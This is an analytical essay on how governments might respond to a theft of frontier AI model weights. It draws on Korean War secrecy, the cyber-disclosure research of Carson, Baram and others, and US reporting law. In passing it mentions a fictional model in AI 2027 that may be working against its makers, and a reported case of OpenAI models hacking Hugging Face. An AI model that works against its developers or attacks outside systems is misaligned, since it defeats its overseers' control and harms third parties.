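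Distillation is much less serious than stealing weights, so Trump could still say in September that the United States was leading "by a lot" after months of Chinese distillation. He would have trouble saying that if China had the newest American model.

The meetings went ahead despite the accusations, but the AI talks didn't yet require either country to share secrets or accept inspections, so the 2026 record can't show whether a more ambitious program would have survived. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thought that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that avoid sensitive details, and warned that distrust could hold it back.

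### What could make talks break down

China would be most likely to walk out of talks if the United States charged or sanctioned Chinese officials by name, as it charged the officers in 2014. The United States would be most likely to cancel a meeting if the news broke unexpectedly just before it, as in 2023. A theft of weights by a Chinese agency could easily lead to both.

The outcome of talks would also depend on what the United States demanded. In 2015 it asked for a promise about future conduct, which China could give without admitting to past theft. If it instead demanded that China delete the stolen weights, Chinese officials would have to admit that they had them, and nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Talks that depended on this demand would probably fail. China would be more likely to accept a new rule against stealing weights by any method or for any motive, which would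 also cover thefts that the 2015 pledge did not.

Economic interests might also no longer keep the two countries talking. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce expires in January. If they let the truce lapse, each would have less to lose by canceling the next meeting over a theft.

Even a temporary break in talks about AI could be harmful. The pause after the balloon lasted four and a half months, and the one after the 2014 charges lasted 16 months. During a pause that long, the technology could change a great deal, and the thief would be starting to run the stolen model.

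## How secrecy can limit escalation

During the Korean War, American and Soviet pilots fought each other for more than two years, and both governments hid it from the public. American officials feared that Americans would demand a wider war if they found out. The episode is the best historical argument for handling a theft of weights quietly. But secrecy would probably do less to restrain the United States and China after a theft than it did in Korea. Voters are unlikely to get as angry about a copied file as about dead pilots, so they would put less pressure on their government to escalate. The officials who knew about the theft would also know that the stolen model was still helping the thief, which could give them a reason to escalate even if the public never found out.

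### Carson's theory

The political scientist Austin Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, asked why governments sometimes keep their rivals' secrets. He studied foreign interventions in wars from the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s to the American occupation of Iraq. His explanation has five steps:

1. A major power secretly joins a war in which a rival has a stake.
2. The rival finds out. Carson concludes that major powers almost always do.
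3. Both governments would rather keep the war small than fight each other on a large scale.
4. The rival says nothing in public, although it could embarrass the intervening government.
5. Leaders on both sides then face less pressure from hawks, the people who want a harder response. Each government also sees the other holding back and takes this as a sign that it wants to limit the war.

Secrecy can limit escalation because the public can't demand revenge for something it doesn't know about. It can also keep governments from assuming the worst about each other. Carson told E-International Relations, in *Austin Carson* (2019), that a government that exposes a breach of a war's limits signals that it doesn't care much about those limits.

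Carson calls this cooperation tacit collusion, an idea he had already applied to Korea in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). Winter-Levy (2019) points out in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that Carson mostly means cooperation that nobody negotiates, rather than a secret deal. Either government can end the cooperation at any time by going public.

Secrecy can limit escalation even when the act is an open secret, meaning that journalists have reported it widely but the governments involved still don't acknowledge it.

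| Situation | What the public knows | What officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Little or nothing | Say nothing, or deny it | Soviet pilots in Korea |
| Open secret | Most of the story, from the press | Still don't acknowledge it | American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s |
| Acknowledged act | What officials confirm | Defend it in public | American ground war in Vietnam |

Refusing to confirm something differs from both kinds of secret because it concerns what officials say, not how much the public knows. An official can decline to comment on a theft that is unknown to the public or one that has been widely reported. This also differs from lying, and the difference matters if the truth comes out later.

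Carson thinks that an open secret still helps to limit a war, though less than a well-kept one. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, asked why the pretense should matter when everyone knows the truth. One likely reason is that both governments can ignore a newspaper report, while a formal accusation forces the accused government to answer and the accuser to say what it will do next.

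### Soviet pilots over Korea

American aircraft dominated the air over Korea until November 1, 1950, when swept-wing jets surprised United Nations pilots near the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. American officials described the attackers as Chinese, but they were Russian, according to a Washington Times (2003) review of a history by Xiaoming Zhang. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Russians wore Chinese uniforms, but that the disguise soon failed because the Americans could hear them speaking Russian over the radio.

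In March 1951, the CIA (1951) warned that the Soviet Union might be planning a more active role in Korea, though there was no direct evidence that Soviet pilots would join the expanded air effort. It also suggested that the Soviet Union would limit any intervention to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines. By July 1952, there was overwhelming evidence that Soviet pilots were taking part. Intercepts from that spring showed that they flew about three quarters of the MiG-15s that fought over North Korea, while Chinese pilots flew only about a tenth (CIA, 1952).

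A top secret intelligence estimate from the same month, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, described "a de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. It judged that Moscow wanted to avoid a global war, and that Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft over North Korea without serious risk, but probably not over territory that UN forces held. So American officials knew about the Soviet pilots and thought they knew how far the Soviet government would go.

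John Schuessler, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, cites estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in the air war, including anti-aircraft crews. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. That figure is probably too high, since air forces tend to overcount their victories.

According to the Korean War Educator, Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later said that Washington kept quiet because Americans would have insisted on striking back, and "we did not want war with the Soviets." Weathersby says that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese to avoid an outcry at home. The intelligence reports show what Washington knew but don't record a decision to conceal it, so the evidence about motives comes from recollections like Nitze's and from historians' work in other files.

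Officials might also have kept quiet to protect their radio intercepts, but that seems a weaker reason. According to a text in papers released by the NSA, anyone could easily monitor and record the pilots' conversations. Its author complained that silence only helped the Russians cover up their aggression. By then the United Nations had publicly mentioned "Russian-speaking" pilots, but only in passing.

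American silence about the Soviet flights depended on Soviet restraint. Carson told the University of Chicago (2020) that Washington could tolerate flights that kept North Korea from losing. He thinks that if the Soviet Union had become "too greedy" and attacked American troops behind their own lines, the United States might have publicized the Soviet role to win support for a response.

The case fits Carson's theory well, but it can't show how much the silence mattered. Truman and Stalin both wanted to avoid an all-out war, and they might have avoided one even if the public had known. The passing reference to Russian-speaking pilots caused no crisis, perhaps because no government followed it with a formal accusation, or because Nitze overestimated how strongly Americans would react.

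### Objections and replies

By Carson's count, his theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, including how leaders reached their decisions. Reviewers mostly praised the book, but *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) collects several objections that also matter for stolen weights.

Schuessler saw a tension in Carson's theory, which assumes that every major power wants to avoid a large war because it would be so terrible, but also that they could easily end up in one. Schuessler asked why hawks would have so much influence, and why rivals would misunderstand each other, if everyone would lose. Carson answered that much escalation is unintended. Each side retaliates for the last step, and leaders use secrecy to regain control of a process none of them planned. This is a reasonable answer for an air war, where one battle in the wrong place could have started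 such a sequence.

Jessica Weeks, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, questioned whether leaders care that much about the national interest. They also want to stay in power, and a president who responds to a threat only in secret may look weak. If the secret leaks, voters may also feel the president evaded the normal checks on executive power. She noted that the book has few cases of democracies intervening only in secret. The United States usually paired its covert operations with public ones.

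Carson conceded that covert action can make a leader look passive. He suggested that a closed-door briefing could reassure hawkish legislators that the president was doing more than it seemed. After a theft of AI weights, such a briefing might satisfy the few members of Congress who attended, but they couldn't tell their colleagues why.

Weeks also suggested that the pattern might be explained by a country's type of government rather than its fear of escalation, because autocracies may both take more risks and find secrecy easier. Carson replied that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman had all used covert intervention. This is good evidence against the claim that only autocrats intervene covertly, but the Chinese government would still find it much easier than the American one to keep a theft secret.

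Carson also raised the problem that a government is more tempted to intervene if it expects its rival to keep quiet, because intervening is then less risky. A thief that expected silence might likewise steal again. In the earlier worked example, however, being named without a further penalty did little to deter the thief. Silence would therefore encourage theft much more if the alternative was a serious public penalty, such as sanctions, than if it was only being named.

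### Whether silence would work after a theft

Stealing weights in peacetime isn't an intervention in a war, so Carson's theory applies only by analogy. Small Wars Journal (2020) notes that he doesn't claim to explain every limited conflict, and he told E-International Relations that secrecy in peacetime often has other motives. He does see countries show similar restraint in ordinary spying. Two countries that keep publicly exposing each other's spies may both learn less about each other than if they had tolerated some spying.

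**Secrecy limits escalation only if both governments want to limit it.** After most thefts they probably would, since both have nuclear weapons and a trade relationship to protect. But Schuessler argued that rivals fight secret wars over things they can accept losing, and that the theory wouldn't apply to a war over Taiwan. The United States could accept losing half a year of its AI lead, but it might feel unable to accept the theft of a model that could automate AI research. Officials who thought that model would decide the race would have little reason to hold back.

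Even if both governments want to limit escalation, secrecy would help less here than it did in the Korean War. Surveys suggest that voters want military force mainly when people have died, so a president could probably announce a theft and still respond mildly. Secrecy would protect the president more from pressure by members of Congress than from pressure by voters. The argument for silence then depends more on what the other government would infer from it.

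**Silence can limit escalation only if the thief recognizes it as restraint.** To do that, the thief must know that the victim has discovered the theft. Soviet commanders could assume that Americans were listening to their pilots, but a spy agency that had copied a file might conclude from silence that nobody had noticed. The victim would therefore have to complain privately or do something else that the thief would recognize as a response.

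The thief could also know that it had been caught and take the victim's silence for weakness. *Article Review 76* (O'Rourke, 2017) raises a similar problem with an article by Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, which argues that covert operations can show a government's determination. O'Rourke pointed out that covert operations usually cost less and carry fewer risks than open ones, so a rival could just as easily conclude that the government wasn't very committed. She counted 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and 6 open ones. In most of the covert cases, the stakes were too low for Washington to send troops.

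Chinese officials might think the Trump administration was hiding a theft to protect the trade truce, since it has already shelved sanctions over Chinese hacking for that reason. A private warning would be more convincing if it came with a penalty, such as cutting off the thief's access to American computing services without saying why. Carson and Yarhi-Milo have studied whether covert retaliation can impose a penalty and show resolve. But harsher retaliation would look less like restraint.

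**Secrecy can limit escalation only while the secret holds.** Soviet pilots' role in the Korean War stayed officially secret for about forty years. The US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the pilots were Chinese, and Soviet veterans began to talk openly only in 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991). China and North Korea also had no obvious reason to publicize how much they relied on Soviet pilots.

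Weeks observed that in Carson's theory, whether one government stays quiet depends partly on whether others do. After a theft of weights, secrecy would also depend on the AI company's employees, investors and competitors, who don't share a government's interest in avoiding a crisis. Some of them might want the public to know. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images and social media among the ways outsiders now expose covert operations. Satellite images wouldn't show someone copying a file, so a person would be more likely than a satellite to expose a theft of weights.

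A leak wouldn't necessarily end the restraint, because governments can leave even a serious report unanswered. No official publicly confirmed the June 2026 report of suspected Chinese access to Mythos, and the presidents met as planned three months later.

**The act must not keep changing the balance of power.** This is the hardest condition to meet. Soviet pilots protected supply lines in a limited area, and the Americans could count their aircraft and see where they flew. Withdrawing the pilots would have ended their effect. A stolen model can keep finding software flaws, writing code and training other models in data centers that the victim can't see into. The victim can also never be sure that the thief has deleted every copy.

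How long officials could hold back depends on how fast the thief catches up. If the victim's lead after the theft is *l* months, its officials will act once the lead falls to *m* months, and the thief closes *r* months of the gap every month, then they will hold back for (*l* − *m*)/*r* months.

| Thief's computing power | Lead after the theft | Lead at which officials act | Gap closed each month | Restraint lasts |
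|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 4 months | 2 months | 0.5 months | 4 months |
| Scarce | 4 months | 2 months | 0.1 months | 20 months |

Twenty months is long enough for the stolen model to become obsolete, so if the thief were short of chips, the theft might never force a confrontation. China's shortage of computing power therefore makes a theft easier to handle quietly. But the victim would have to guess *r*. If officials believed it was 0.5 when it was really 0.1, they would lose patience after four months, although the thief had closed less than half a month of the gap.

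Announcing the theft wouldn't change *r* directly, because the thief would still have the weights. It could shorten the period of restraint if voters or legislators insisted that the government act at a larger lead than officials would have chosen. So a stolen model that keeps working makes restraint harder whether or not the theft is public, and doesn't by itself make disclosure the better choice.

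Carson and Allison Carnegie found another reason for silence in their research on nuclear weapons. The United States sometimes hides intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs because exposing a violation can make other states doubt that anyone is obeying the rules, and can make the violator seem more threatening. American leaders feared that exposing Israel's program would lead other states to start their own. The harm from exposure depends largely on whether the violation can be undone. A theft of weights can't be undone, so announcing one could frighten other states without offering them a remedy. But an announcement couldn't undermine a treaty against stealing weights, because there isn't one, and most governments already assume that their rivals spy.

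### The theft in AI 2027

Secrecy doesn't stop officials from escalating on their own. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) illustrates this with a fictional story. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model from an invented American company called OpenBrain. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House.

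The president then authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the model. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a well-protected site cut off from outside networks. Both countries also reposition military forces around Taiwan.

Nobody tells the public about the theft before the story splits into its two endings. The public first learns of OpenBrain's secret work in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that a later model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The memo is unrelated to the theft. So voters in this story can't have pushed the president to retaliate.

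AI 2027 is fiction, so it shows only that secret escalation is plausible, not that it is likely. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the president's decisions are still invented. Both countries show some restraint in the story. Cyberattacks are easier to deny than air strikes, and the two countries don't go to war over the theft. By August, China's DeepCent is developing at only half the pace of America's OpenBrain, mainly because it has too few chips, and the gap will probably grow. American officials still ask the Pentagon to draw up secret plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centers in case the US loses its lead.

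### What silence costs

Secrecy leaves the response to a few people, with fewer others able to catch their mistakes. The Fuchs and Venona cases showed that officials working in secret can misjudge a theft and leave their own analysts uninformed. After a theft of weights, officials might wrongly assume that the thief could run the model on a huge scale. Outside chip experts could correct them, but only if they knew about the theft.

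Congress would also have trouble overseeing the response. A few cleared legislators could question the president in private, but they couldn't hold public hearings, and their colleagues might vote on AI security budgets without knowing that a company's best model had just been stolen. If the president retaliated with a cyberattack, voters couldn't judge whether that had been wise. Carson told the University of Chicago that the public loses whenever a government hides something, whatever its reason, because people can't consider the hidden facts when judging their leaders.

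A theft is good evidence that companies should pause until their models are secure, but people outside the government can't use that evidence if the theft stays secret. The officials who can use it may be the least inclined to, since many have spent years trying to preserve the lead. In *AI 2027*, legislators start demanding a halt only after the whistleblower's leak. Publicity could just as well strengthen the people who want to go faster, but secrecy prevents the public from debating whether the theft justifies a pause.

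Silence can also turn into deception. In the Korean case, American officials described the Soviet pilots as Chinese. Winter-Levy asks how people should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public to avoid a wider war. Truman had a strong defense, because he was trying to prevent a war with another nuclear power. A president who hid a theft to protect a trade deal, or to spare a company embarrassment, would have a much weaker defense.

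When a secret like this comes out, people wonder what else their government is hiding. The truth about Korea emerged so late that few of the officials responsible were still in office. A theft of weights could come out within weeks, while the officials who hid it were asking the public to trust them about AI safety. Allies would be suspicious too, especially if they had been using the stolen model to protect their own networks. Officials who had only refused to comment could say they were protecting an investigation, but those who had denied the theft would struggle to be believed, even if they next warned that the stolen model had become dangerous.

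## Partial, delayed and private disclosure

A government that discovers a theft of weights can tell only some people, withhold the thief's name, or wait. These options avoid some of the harm that publicity does, and American law allows them in many cases. State laws on AI incidents don't require a company to report stolen weights unless someone gets hurt. A federal rule for companies that must file public reports does require an announcement, but the government can postpone it for about four months. The main danger is that the news leaks. In the illustrative estimates below, a short delay followed by a prepared accusation usually does less harm than a year of silence or an immediate announcement.

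### The options

| Option | Who learns what | What it allows | What it avoids or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the government | Officials and investigators learn of the theft | An investigation and emergency security orders | Gives rivals no reason to hurry, but leaves other AI companies unwarned |
| Brief selected legislators and allies | A few more people learn of it, in confidence | Money for security and help in tracing the thief | Avoids public anger, but makes a leak likelier |
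| Confront the thief privately | The thief learns that the victim knows | Threats or bargains that neither side has to defend in public | Protects talks, but ends any chance of watching the thief unnoticed |
| Announce a breach without a culprit | Everyone learns that someone stole a model | Tighter security across the industry | Avoids a formal accusation, but may still make rivals hurry |
| Delay | Nobody new learns anything until the chosen date | Time to close the breach and let a summit pass | Postpones the effects of publicity and may reduce them |
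| Name the thief with a response ready | Everyone learns who did it and what the penalty is | Deterrence, if the penalty is large enough | Strains talks and may raise hostility |

A government can combine these forms of disclosure. It could warn other AI companies about the intruder's tools without naming the company whose weights were stolen, while diplomats confront the thief. The warning would work much like the confidential channel in Ding's model.

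*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) lists summoning an ambassador, delivering a formal protest and expelling diplomats as ways to confront a state privately. Expulsions are the hardest of these to keep quiet. China has reportedly raised its own complaints about hacking privately at summits, so Chinese officials would be familiar with the practice. A complaint might also go through the planned US-China incident channel.

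Withholding the culprit's name may not keep it out of the news for long. F5, a Seattle networking software company, learned on August 9, 2025 that hackers had broken in. GeekWire reported that they had stolen some of its source code and details of software flaws. F5 announced the breach on October 15 and blamed a "nation-state" without saying which. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) named China the next day, citing people familiar with the matter. Australia's conclusion took longer to come out after hackers broke into its parliament's network in early 2019. About seven months passed before Reuters reported that the government had privately concluded China was responsible.

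Withholding the name of the state responsible can still protect talks, because its government can ignore a press report that accuses it. Withholding the name does much less to calm competitors, who would learn that a model had been stolen and could guess who had it.

Delaying disclosure gives investigators time to be sure of their findings, and Hedgecock and Sukin's survey suggests that late discovery also makes the public less eager to retaliate. But the thief can use the model in the meantime, and companies that don't know about the intruder can't look for it.

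### Baram's scale and the Israeli-Iranian cases

Gil Baram, a scholar of cyber conflict, has studied how governments choose between secrecy and publicity after an attack. Baram (2021), in *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, describes four strategies:

- **Full concealment.** The victim says nothing. This removes the pressure to respond and lets the victim watch or deceive an attacker who thinks nobody has noticed.
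- **Partial concealment.** The victim admits visible damage but blames something else, such as a malfunction.
- **Publicity without attribution.** The victim announces the attack but names nobody, perhaps to protect its intelligence sources or its relations with the attacker.
- **Publicity with attribution.** The victim names the attacker, which can rally allies and help to establish what states regard as unacceptable.

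In 2018, Singapore disclosed that hackers had stolen 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's, but it didn't name the attacker. Officials said the attack wasn't the work of casual hackers or criminal gangs and cited operational security as the reason for not saying more. Outside experts suspected China, and Baram thinks officials may also have wanted to protect trade with China.

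Israel and Iran used several of these strategies within a few months in 2020. In April, hackers tried to interfere with Israel's water and sewage systems. Israel confirmed an attempted breach without naming a culprit. The press blamed Iran, which kept silent. Baram (2022) argues in *How the cyberwar between Iran and Israel has intensified* that this response let Israel get ahead of the news while minimizing the risk of escalation.

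But on May 9, fifteen days after the attack, the computers directing traffic at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port crashed, putting it out of action for days. The Washington Post reported that Israel had caused the crash in retaliation. *Cyberwar Between Iran and Israel Out in the Open* (Baram, Ram and Ben Israel, 2021) calls the response disproportionate. If the report was right, Israel was much more careful in its statements than in its actions. Iranian officials first blamed a malfunction, then admitted a cyberattack.

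In July an explosion damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Senior Iranian officials said they knew who was responsible but preferred not to say, and a spokesman threatened a serious response if a foreign government was involved. Israel's defense minister would neither confirm nor deny an Israeli role.

Baram and colleagues suggest that the unusual openness of these exchanges may have caused the escalation. It is just as plausible that the escalation caused the openness, because attacks on water systems and ports are more provocative and harder to hide than spying.

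A theft of weights leaves no visible damage, so it would be easier to hide completely than the port attack was for Iran. Partial concealment would matter mainly if the company's response attracted attention. A company that suddenly withdrew a model or locked researchers out of its systems might call it maintenance, but a false explanation could be exposed, as Iran's was. If the thief didn't know the theft had been discovered, the victim could also leave a sabotaged model for it to steal. That would work only if the thief came back and the company was confident it could protect the real model.

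Going public is common in the operations that researchers know about. In *Public Secrets* (2023), Baram found that defenders used public strategies in 50 percent of cases from 1996 to 2019, and perpetrators in 20 percent. The true share for defenders is probably lower, because the data wouldn't include attacks that both sides kept secret.

### Deciding whether to name the thief

Baram's scale sets out what a victim can do. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) offers a framework of five things a government should understand before it names a culprit. The right-hand column applies the framework to stolen weights.

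| What to understand | Questions after a theft of weights |
|---|---|
| The operation | Did the thief get the whole model, and can it get in again? |
| The actor | Was it a spy agency, a contractor or a company acting alone? |
| The geopolitical environment | Is a summit or a trade deadline close? |
| Allies' positions and activities | Would they join the accusation, and are they watching the same hackers? |
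| The legal context | Does a reporting deadline apply, and could prosecutors use the evidence? |

Egloff and Smeets argue that naming a culprit can succeed only if the government has a consistent goal, and that it should assess the possible harm case by case. When weights are stolen, the right kind of disclosure depends on that goal. A government that wants to protect other AI companies can warn them confidentially. If it wants to deter the next theft, it should name the thief and impose a penalty at the same time, since an accusation without a penalty may encourage other thieves. If it mainly wants to save a negotiation, it has good reason to complain in private.

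These goals can conflict. Officials might name the thief to look tough, then drop the penalty to save a summit. The accusation would then create hostility but little deterrence. The framework can help officials spot this mistake, but it can't determine how much weight they should give a summit compared with deterrence.

Rupp and Paulus also cite the same article on the risk that an accusation will end access that spies use to collect intelligence. If the United States knew about a theft because it was reading the thief's messages, a detailed accusation could end its best way of learning what the thief was doing with the model. Rupp and Paulus add that a mistaken accusation would damage the government's credibility, and that blaming a state can affect whether a victim can claim on its insurance. The company might therefore prefer that officials not name the culprit, even if they were ready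 to.

### How long the secret could last

Even quiet handling involves quite a lot of people, from the company's board and lawyers to investigators, officials and a few legislators. Suppose 100 people know, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking the secret in any month. The chance of a leak is then about 5 percent a month, and the secret survives a year with a probability of

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54 percent.

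If 200 people know the secret, the chance that it lasts a year drops to about 30 percent. Briefing allies and legislators therefore makes a leak more likely, even if every one of them is trustworthy. The calculation treats each person's decision to leak as independent, but someone who has just lost an argument about how to respond to the theft is more likely to leak.

Some secrets last longer than a 5 percent monthly leak rate would suggest. The investigation of China's suspected theft of W-88 warhead data stayed out of the news for more than three years, which would have had only about a 16 percent chance at that rate. But that case mostly involved officials with security clearances. An AI company's staff often change jobs and talk to friends at other labs, so 5 percent may be too low for a theft that many of them knew about.

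Outsiders can also reveal a theft. In April 2021, the security company FireEye published a report on a hacking group targeting German politicians, and Baram notes that Germany could no longer hide the campaign afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which announced the breach five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. If weights were stolen, a cloud provider might notice the transfer, or users might recognize the model's behavior in a product that the thief's country released. A thief that kept the model inside a spy agency would be much harder to expose.

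### What the law requires

A company that has to file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, must disclose a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, covers Google's parent, Alphabet, and any AI developer that lists its shares in the United States, but not developers that don't have to file these reports.

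The theft of a leading model would almost certainly be material to a company whose main business is AI. A large company with many other businesses could argue that the theft wasn't material, because it still had the original model and so had lost no revenue. A company has four business days to file after it decides that an incident is material. The filing has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, according to guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023). It doesn't have to name the thief.

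The attorney general can delay the filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, followed by another 30 and a possible final 60, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. If the attorney general decides during a delay that the risk has passed, the company must file within four business days, according to Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks*. A separate rule keeps classified information out of filings, so the government might be able to hide parts of a theft for longer.

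F5 used this exception. According to its filing, the Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, 2025, 34 days after the company discovered the hackers. The public found out 33 days later. A delay is allowed only if disclosure itself would be dangerous. Officials could easily argue this while hackers were still inside a network, but would struggle to if they only wanted to protect a trade deal.

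The rule may not last. Gharia (2026) reports that five banking and financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal it or narrow it considerably. The SEC doesn't appear to have done either.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the definition published by Counsel Stack. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording.

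| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover a theft that has hurt nobody? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Four business days after the company judges it material | Yes, if the company has SEC reporting duties and the theft is material | The main facts, possibly after a delay |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
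| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2028 |

California and New York both considered broader rules. California lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier version of New York's law covered the unauthorized disclosure of weights if it raised the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Some lawyers' summaries still describe that version, which can make the law look stricter than it is.

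If a thief used the model in an attack that injured people, the developer might then have to report the original theft, perhaps months after it happened. The report would still go to a state office, and New York exempts such reports from its public records law. Both laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they would not cover a very capable model trained with fewer.

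In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that Illinois uses the same definition and argue that developers should have to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody. This change is sensible because it would inform officials of the theft without informing rivals, provided the reports stayed confidential. It would also take the decision to tell the government away from the company, which has commercial reasons to say nothing.

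The laws restrict false statements more than they restrict silence. New York forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their published safety frameworks, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights. A company whose model had just been stolen could decline to comment, but it would risk breaking the law if it said publicly that those protections had worked. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

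### When a leak makes silence the worse choice

The following invented numbers count only the harm that depends on how the victim's side handles the theft. Suppose announcing the theft immediately does 10 units of harm, for example by provoking rivals and interrupting talks. Keeping it secret for a full year does 4, because other companies aren't warned and the thief isn't publicly punished. If the secret leaks, the harm is 10 plus a leak penalty, x, for the added distrust caused by the concealment.

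With a 5 percent chance of a leak each month, the chance of a leak within the year is 46 percent. The expected harm of silence is then

0.54 × 4 + 0.46 × (10 + x) ≈ 6.8 + 0.46x.

This equals the 10 units of harm from an immediate announcement when x is about 7. Silence is therefore better than an immediate announcement as long as a leak would do less than about 17 units of harm in total.

The result depends heavily on the leak rate. At 2 percent a month, the penalty above which an immediate announcement is better rises to about 22. At 10 percent it falls to 2.4, so almost any extra anger about the concealment would make it better to announce immediately.

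A third choice is for officials to wait two months and then name the thief with a penalty and allied support ready. In this example, the preparation cuts the harm of the announcement from 10 to 7. The chance of a leak during those two months is just under 10 percent.

| Leak penalty | Announce at once | Announce after two months | Stay silent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
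| 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 10.2 | 20.5 |

The short delay does the least expected harm when the leak penalty is between about 1.5 and 28. This assumes that officials use the time well. If they were no better prepared after two months, the announcement would still do 10 units of harm, and the delay would only have added the risk of a leak.

The model probably overstates the harm of a late leak in one respect, because the theft of nearly obsolete weights should alarm competitors less. But concealment also looks worse the longer it lasts. Nobody has measured how large the penalty for concealment would be, though an outright denial or deaths caused by the stolen AI would probably increase it.

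Officials can reduce the penalty in advance by setting a date for the announcement, recording their reasons for waiting, and giving both to the legislators they brief. If the story then leaked in the fifth week, they could show that they had planned to publish it in the ninth.
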